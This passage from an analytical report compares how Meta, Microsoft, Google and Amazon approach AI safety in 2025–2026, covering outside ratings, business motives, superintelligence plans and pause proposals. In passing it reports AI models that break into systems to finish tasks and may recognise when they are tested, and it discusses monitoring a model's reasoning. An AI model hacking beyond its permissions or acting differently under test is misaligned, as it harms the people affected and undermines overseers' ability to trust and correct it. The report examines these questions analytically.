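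The Future of Life Institute says this discretion lets experts emphasise what they consider critical, but concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgements. One of the seven experts is Stuart Russell, who debated Meta's Yann LeCun in 2019. The other raters left less to discretion. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. Two members of Wang's team each scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of 480 scores before discussing the rest.

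All the ratings that rely on documents are limited by what companies disclose. The institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may keep a promise without publishing evidence, but think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence, since companies can raise their scores by publishing more. Stelling and colleagues give a similar answer, and add that a rater can't detect a company that promises a lot and does little unless someone audits it. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised.

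The Future of Life Institute's motives also raise a question. It states that the Index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies, and its president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation when the winter grades came out, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company openly trying to build superintelligence, as Meta is, can hardly sign it.

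The effect on the grades is probably small, because the indicator is one of ten in one of six domains. It would account for about a sixtieth of the total if experts weighted all ten equally. The institute responds to the charge of bias by saying that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them. It also publishes the evidence they used. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose that it helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

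### What the ratings measure about each doctrine

Google DeepMind's doctrine is the easiest to rate because the raters look for much the same things that responsible scaling promises, such as measurable thresholds and matching safeguards. Its low marks are therefore more significant. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for defining how much risk it would accept, because it tied its critical levels to "severe harm" without defining the term. Version 3.1 of the framework still leaves that unclear.

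None of the ratings tests Zuckerberg's claim that spreading AI widely makes people safer. In the Index, open release should help Meta on support for outside researchers and hurt it on the indicator for protecting safeguards from retraining. Meta's weak result for transparency is more damaging. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but Meta finished in the bottom half. Anyone could download the rated model, Llama 4, but Meta disclosed comparatively little about how it was built.

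Amazon's scores fit its view of severe risk as a product-security problem. It earned 74% for security measures and 11% for identifying risks. The pattern goes back to 2023, when Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored the policies that companies had written for the first AI safety summit. *AI Safety Policies* gave Amazon 58%, praising the physical security of its data centres and taking off points because the company didn't commit to outside audits.

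Independent raters have hardly tested Microsoft's doctrine. Its scores of 73% for the White House commitments and 3% from AI Lab Watch predate Suleyman's essay on humanist superintelligence, and its 2025 framework didn't cover loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment across the industry, with a median score of 6%. Microsoft's code of conduct came after all of these ratings, and the Future of Life Institute's Index doesn't include the company.

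## Whether business interests explain the doctrines

None of the ratings measures whether a company believes its own doctrine. Sceptics have reason to question whether the four companies believe theirs, because each holds a view of AI risk that suits the way it makes money. If business interests produce a doctrine, it will probably change when the business does, including when following it would be expensive.

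### How each doctrine fits the business

Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter of 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. AI models are mostly a cost to Meta, so it gains when they become cheap. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, argues that every developer has already paid to train its models, so what matters is how much each gives up by publishing one. If Meta earned $50 million a year from selling access to a model and lost all of it by publishing the weights, a 0.02% rise in advertising revenue would replace the money. A company that depends on selling access could not make up the loss this way. Zuckerberg's claim that wide distribution makes people safer presents this commercial advantage as a public service. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the August essay and no mention of advertising.

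Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which want software that does what they expect. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, writes that businesses would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". A bank would want an AI system that stays within its limits even if nobody feared an AI takeover, so containment is also a selling point.

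Amazon rents out computing power and sells access to many developers' models. Its cloud division brought in $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 23% of the company's sales, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon would sell less if it warned customers about every model it offers, and the developers disagree with one another about the danger. But it can sell permissions and filters alongside any model.

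Google charges for Gemini as a hosted service, so it has a commercial reason to keep the weights of its strongest models private. Responsible scaling gives it a safety reason to do the same. The policy also allows Google to publish the small Gemma models, which attract developers and take few customers from Gemini.

### What the companies own of their rivals

Three of the companies also profit from developers whose doctrines differ from their own.

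| Investor | Developer | Share owned | Value of the share | Computing the developer has promised to buy from the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% | $135 billion (October 2025) | A further $250 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | $161 billion (November 2026) | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | $147 billion (November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

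The Microsoft figures come from the company's new agreement with OpenAI, announced on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Their earlier contract had barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. The new agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. It kept a limit on computing power only for AGI work that uses OpenAI's technology, and set that limit far above that of the leading systems of the time.

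Nine days later Suleyman announced his superintelligence team and its "humanist" aims. The timing is good evidence that business interests shaped the doctrine's public launch, since Microsoft could hardly have advertised a safer superintelligence while a contract stopped it from building one.

The two companies loosened their ties again in an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though it keeps a licence until 2032, and it no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft therefore earns money from OpenAI's growth while building models to compete with it.

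Amazon's position is similar. It had invested about $18 billion for its non-voting stake in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's second-quarter results, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, recorded $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from Anthropic. That was more than three times its cloud division's operating income of $16.6 billion. Amazon also invested $15 billion in OpenAI early in the year, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

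Yet Amazon's public position differs from Anthropic's despite that large stake. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, Amazon didn't join him. A slowdown would have reduced demand for computing, so if business interest explains Amazon's position, its cloud business mattered more than its Anthropic shares.

### What three leaders said earlier

The rival explanation is that the leaders mean what they say. If so, they should have held similar views before they had their present jobs or products.

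Suleyman held some of his views on AI safety before he joined Microsoft. Albergotti thinks his concern is genuine because he was talking about the subject long before ChatGPT. *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023, six months before he joined the company, and called for outside audits and chip controls, which would also have burdened the AI company he was then running. As early as June 2015, when he worked at Google, he told a London audience that AI would be a tool "whose capabilities we limit". But in the same talk he called existential risk a distraction from more pressing ethical questions, so his alarm is newer than his belief in control.

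LeCun's record is harder to explain by business interests. He co-wrote his essay against fears of an AI takeover more than three years before Meta published its first Llama model. By his own account, he joined the company in 2013 on condition that his laboratory could publish its research. However, Meta has since dropped LeCun's argument about motives, and Zuckerberg defends openness on other grounds. Meta still supports openness despite changing its argument, so it may have had other reasons for this position.

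Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded the original company with Suleyman and Shane Legg in 2010. He had little to sell then, but he had investors to please, and one of the earliest, Jaan Tallinn, was a prominent funder of AI risk research. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In a *TIME* interview published in January 2023, Hassabis advocated "not moving fast and breaking things".

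At least one of these early convictions did not last. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that presented the new principles and cited global competition for leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind on the merits, but Google's defence business was growing at the time.

A leader's long-held beliefs show that the leader is sincere, but not that the company is acting on those beliefs, because companies choose their leaders. Microsoft needed someone to run its consumer AI and could have hired someone who thought containment was a waste of time. Business interests may shape the doctrines mostly through such choices, which determine which sincere people speak for a company.

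### Meta's changes of course in 2026

Meta is the best test of whether business interests explain the doctrines, because it changed its release policy several times in 2026. Since Meta makes its money from advertising, it loses little by publishing its models. Both this and Zuckerberg's belief in spreading power should lead Meta to publish them. Neither explains why Meta kept Muse Spark private in April, or why in October it published an older model but kept its stronger new one, Muse Wonder, private.

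Advertising revenue still mattered to Meta after April, so the business-interest explanation needs another factor. Meta had begun to sell access to its models. Fortune (2025) noted that Zuckerberg had considered Meta largely exempt from the usual commercial worry that rivals will copy an open model. That worry applies more to Meta as it earns more from selling access. A company in that position would publish the models that no longer give it a lead and withhold the one that still does. All of Meta's main releases in 2026 fit this pattern.

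Safety concerns explain Meta's decision to keep its strongest models private nearly as well as business interests do. Meta had rated Muse Spark's biological risk as high without safeguards, and Alexandr Wang gave safety as one of two reasons for the decision.

The two are easier to separate in August. On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with private weights and no mention of publishing them. It offered customers a steep discount if they let Meta train on their requests and the model's answers. Meta would not get that data from people who ran the model on their own machines. Five days later it promised to publish the weights, having announced no new safety finding in between. Patience thinks that a change made within a week looks like a response to something and points to the popularity of Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) adds that Meta wanted to reassure investors and needed a political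 argument for government support.

The reversal may have been less abrupt than the five days suggest, because the promise came out with Zuckerberg's long essay, which was probably under way before the launch. Even so, competition explains the August decision better than a change in the measured risk does.

The interest theory also has a weakness, because a sceptic can explain an open release by advertising and a closed one by sales, so no decision could prove the theory wrong. It becomes testable only if the sceptic makes a prediction in advance. For example, the sceptic could predict that Meta will publish Muse Wonder only after it has a better model, whatever the safety tests show, or that Meta would publish less if it took the lead from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg's doctrine implies the opposite in both cases, since the danger he describes is a leading model in private hands.

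### Which models Google opens

Like Meta, Google earns most of its money from advertising, yet it keeps its Gemini models private. Advertising alone therefore can't explain Meta's openness. The difference is that Google has a large cloud business that sells Gemini.

Google's Gemma models are a poor test of whether business interests explain its doctrine, because a safety team and a sales team would both prefer to publish small models. Gemma 4, for example, has a version with 31 billion parameters. A model of that size is less likely than a larger one to reach a critical capability level or replace a Gemini subscription.

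Google's treatment of retired Gemini models would help separate its safety motives from its commercial ones. If a model never set off an alert, Google no longer sells it, and better open models are available, Google's thresholds would give little reason to withhold the weights. Yet Google doesn't appear to have released the weights of any retired Gemini model. Such a release is possible, since Elon Musk's company xAI did it with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Google might reasonably answer that an old model still reveals how it builds new ones, but that is a commercial reason.

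AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, gives a clearer result, although it isn't a general-purpose model. Google published AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and soon let companies use it freely. When AlphaFold 3 appeared in May 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business that Hassabis also ran. Google held back the code for six months, then released it for non-commercial use and gave the weights only to academics who applied.

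Checking applicants for AlphaFold 3 is a sensible precaution because the model handles more kinds of molecule than its predecessor. But safety doesn't justify excluding companies, since a drug company is no more likely than a university to make a weapon. Commercial interest explains that exclusion, and Google made little effort to hide it. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial work.

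### Where Microsoft and Amazon surprise

Suleyman warned in September that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. If Microsoft as a whole believed this, it would have reason to stop selling Claude, but it still offers Claude through its cloud. In November it also joined a group of companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, as Lichtenberg reported. Suleyman doesn't run the cloud or choose Microsoft's investments, so his warning may be sincere. If so, containment is the doctrine of his division, and Microsoft doesn't apply it to models it buys from others.

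Amazon's conduct in June is evidence against the business explanation. Its own researchers made the finding that reached the US government shortly before Fable 5's withdrawal, and a company protecting its investment would have kept quiet. At November's share price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion, and Amazon also lost sales of Fable 5 on its own cloud.

The report fits Amazon's doctrine better than it fits a wish to hurt a competitor to its Nova models. Amazon's staff found a security flaw in a product and treated it as a security flaw. The company began winding down most of the Nova line the following month, which makes the competitive motive weak.

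### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Chan and Ortutay quote an advocate of open-source AI who agrees with Zuckerberg that shared access helps people defend against hackers. He also thinks that only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's models. These opinions are consistent, because whether shared access helps defenders is a separate question from who profits.

The business interests behind the four doctrines don't determine whether the doctrines are sound. Zuckerberg's case against concentrated power would be just as strong if Meta were in another business, and Russell's objection to LeCun doesn't depend on who employed LeCun. Commercial interest can also improve an argument. Amazon understands access controls partly because it sells them, and Meta has good reason to look for faults in its rivals' case for keeping models private.

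Motive does matter when a company asks people to take its word. A statement against the company's own interest deserves more weight than one that helps it, as does restraint that costs it money. Meta's assurance that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds and Google's judgement that Gemini's break-ins were not misalignment both favour the company that made them, so outsiders need the test results before they can rely on either.

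## Whether the four approaches have become more alike since 2025

The four businesses are more alike than they were at the start of 2025. Microsoft now trains large models of its own, and Meta has begun to sell access to its models, as Google and Amazon already did. If commercial interests shape the doctrines, the doctrines should have become more alike too.

### The turn to superintelligence

Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025 and published his memo on personal superintelligence a month later. Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team on 6 November, once its new agreement with OpenAI allowed it.

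Google DeepMind had less need to change course, because its founders had been working towards AGI since 2010. Its researchers had published their long paper on AGI safety in April 2025. Amazon doesn't appear to have made an equivalent announcement. It used the name AGI for the division that built its Nova models, but the group that took over the work is called Frontier Model Research. Axios included Google and Meta, but not Amazon, in its list of companies with ambitions similar to Microsoft's.

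Meta and Microsoft used "superintelligence" to mean different things. Zuckerberg meant a general assistant that pursues its owner's goals, while Suleyman meant a set of specialised systems with limited autonomy. But Suleyman still favoured rapid development. He told Axios "We are accelerationists", and he said of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) expected the computing power behind frontier models to grow another thousandfold within three years.

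### Four points of comparison

| | Early 2025 | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in the framework | Only Google covers loss of control | All but Amazon cover it | Microsoft, Meta and Google closer; Amazon further away |
| Form of the rules | Microsoft and Meta promise to stop developing a model they can't make safe | Only Microsoft does | Closer, partly because promises weakened |
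| Release of the strongest model | Only Meta publishes the weights | Only Amazon does | Meta closer to Google and Microsoft; Amazon further away |
| Leaders on human control | Meta's chief AI scientist dismisses the danger of losing it | Leaders at Microsoft, Meta and Google all speak of the danger | Closer in words |

The four companies' coverage of risks has converged less than it appears to. Across five risks (weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control and harmful manipulation), a difference is counted whenever one company in a pair covers a risk and the other doesn't. The six pairs had six differences in total in March 2025 and have seven in late 2026. Without Amazon, the total falls from four to two over the same period. But it stays at four if a risk counts as covered only when a company has levels for it, because Microsoft has none for loss of control or manipulation.

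The rules have become more similar. Meta may release a dangerous model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower, and Microsoft's limit is medium or lower. Microsoft and Google also both want to be able to read a model's reasoning. Microsoft's draft code forbids its models to hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026), and Google lists monitoring a model's working notes among its safeguards. Google and Meta, however, moved towards Amazon on stopping development, which Amazon had never promised to do.

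Amazon has replaced Meta as the outlier on releases, because Ergo appears to be the strongest model Amazon has built.

### What leaders mean by human control

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly argued about who wanted people to stay in charge. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

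Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Suleyman, who had attacked Anthropic's training methods two months earlier, sided with him against the slogans.

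Neither Wang nor Amodei wanted AI to govern people, so their exchange doesn't show how far the companies agree about harder cases. Suppose an AI system runs a power grid and makes 10,000 decisions a day. Its engineers can switch it off at any time but can review only 200 of those decisions. Wang could call this human control because people can stop the system, while a critic could call it a handover because nobody reviews 98% of its decisions. Meta's plan to give billions of people agents that act for them would create many such cases, which Wang's sentence doesn't settle.

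A company also gives up very little by speaking up for human control. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing decisions to AI feeds a public backlash. That worry gives them a reason to endorse human control publicly, whatever they believe.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the phrase another meaning in September. He said on the All-In podcast that AI must serve people and stay completely under their control, according to the transcript in 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, a Chinese report. He then talked about control by business customers, who want to tune a model on their own data, see its full reasoning and keep their trade secrets. Giving customers this control would not ensure that the model accepts being shut down.

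### Offers to pause, and their conditions

Companies could lose more by making statements about slowing down. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each of the four companies covered here either took a position afterwards or already had one.

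| Who | What they would accept | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | A slower pace, or a pause | Other companies and countries join, and someone works out the details |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Stopping work on a system | It might "run away from us", with no test for this |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Stopping to repair a failure | A laboratory finds one |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Each laboratory setting a safe pace | The laboratory's own judgement |
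| Amazon's spokesperson | Full testing before release | No slowdown offered |

Hassabis has gone furthest towards creating an institution to apply such a condition. In July he proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Nadella supported the smaller step of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate*, 2026).

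Zuckerberg rejected coordination within days of Amodei's essay. He wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he added, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He later said that companies could pause over safety concerns, but he still opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

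This is a good reply to offers to stop only if everyone else does, because a company that thinks its next model is dangerous can stop today. But Zuckerberg leaves each laboratory to decide when a model is dangerous, and a company might also delay a new agent because it doesn't work well yet.

His refusal matters a great deal if other companies will pause only when everyone does. Suppose there are five American laboratories, including Meta, each with an 80% chance of being willing to pause. If all five must agree, the chance of a pause is 33% (0.8^5), or zero if Meta is certain to refuse. If three are enough, the chance is 94%, or 82% without Meta. Hassabis hasn't specified how many companies would have to join, or which ones.

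Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, takes the stricter view that coordinated efforts fail if one party doesn't comply. This view is convincing for competition, since customers may switch to the company that doesn't comply, but too pessimistic for misalignment, because one laboratory's restraint still helps.

Amodei added his own condition, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. If the lead is six months and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead lasts a year. That could be long enough to finish a round of safety work, but the American companies would then have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too.

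### Law, competition or shared evidence

Laws may explain when the companies revised their written rules, but they don't explain all of the changes. Microsoft, Google and Meta all revised their frameworks between February and April 2026, soon after California's law took effect. If laws and industry bodies were making the companies more alike, the frameworks should also come to cover the risks that the law lists, and companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice should change most. But Meta added loss of control to its framework despite refusing to sign the Code, while Amazon signed it and added nothing to its published framework. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so membership can't explain the difference. The laws also don't explain the changes in release policy, since none of them requires a company to keep weights private.

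Competition explains the releases better. If it drives companies' decisions, a company with a lead will sell its best model, one trying to catch up will give models away to win developers, and companies will drop burdensome promises when their rivals do. Meta closed its best model as it caught up with the leaders, and Amazon opened Ergo after winding down most of its Nova line. Google and Meta both loosened their promises to stop development. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, applies the same reasoning to the slowdown debate and suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. Competition explains less well why Microsoft kept its promise to pause, or why Meta added tests for loss of control that can only delay its products. Outsiders can test the explanation by watching whether Amazon stops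 publishing its best models if it catches up.

The companies might also be learning from the same evidence. If so, their rules should change soon after serious incidents, especially at the companies whose models were involved. The break-ins by Google's and Meta's models came to light after the spring revisions, so they can't have prompted those changes, and neither company appears to have revised its framework in response.

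The incidents seem to have affected what leaders say more than they have affected the rules. The September statements followed a summer of disclosures about such incidents. Microsoft also partly tied the timing of its draft code to recent large hacking campaigns in which attackers used AI agents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). But people ran those campaigns, so the campaigns are better evidence of misuse than of models escaping control, the danger the code mainly addresses.

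None of these explanations shows why Amazon has not changed its approach, since it faces the same laws and rivals as the others and has seen the same incidents. One possible reason is that its Nova models were too weak for stricter rules to matter much, which may not be true of Ergo.

### What still divides them

Meta is still the only one of the four to argue that keeping a powerful model private is itself dangerous. Nadella came close in September, when he said it was a good thing that open models hold closed ones in check. He compared closed models to Windows and open ones to Linux, much as Zuckerberg had compared them to Unix and Linux in 2024. But Nadella was mainly concerned with price. He argued that businesses that build applications on the models can't survive if the companies that own the models take all the profit.

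When one model is far ahead of the rest, Zuckerberg's reasoning implies that its owner should publish it soon, because the lead itself is dangerous, while Nadella's implies that a cheaper open model a few months later is enough. Meta's conduct since April fits Nadella's argument better.

Microsoft's leaders disagree with each other about loss of control, as the companies do. Suleyman warns of a "silicon species", while Nadella says that an agent that hacks into a system to finish its task has a bug. If a database fault were destroying data, he said, the only choice would be to stop and fix it. Even so, he wants companies to stop work over such failures, monitor their agents continuously and let in outside testers.

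The comparison with a database no longer holds after the repair. If engineers fix a database and run it 1,000 times without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. Someone who thinks an AI model only had a bug would resume work after 1,000 clean runs, but someone who suspects that the model recognised the test would also want to see its record in ordinary work.
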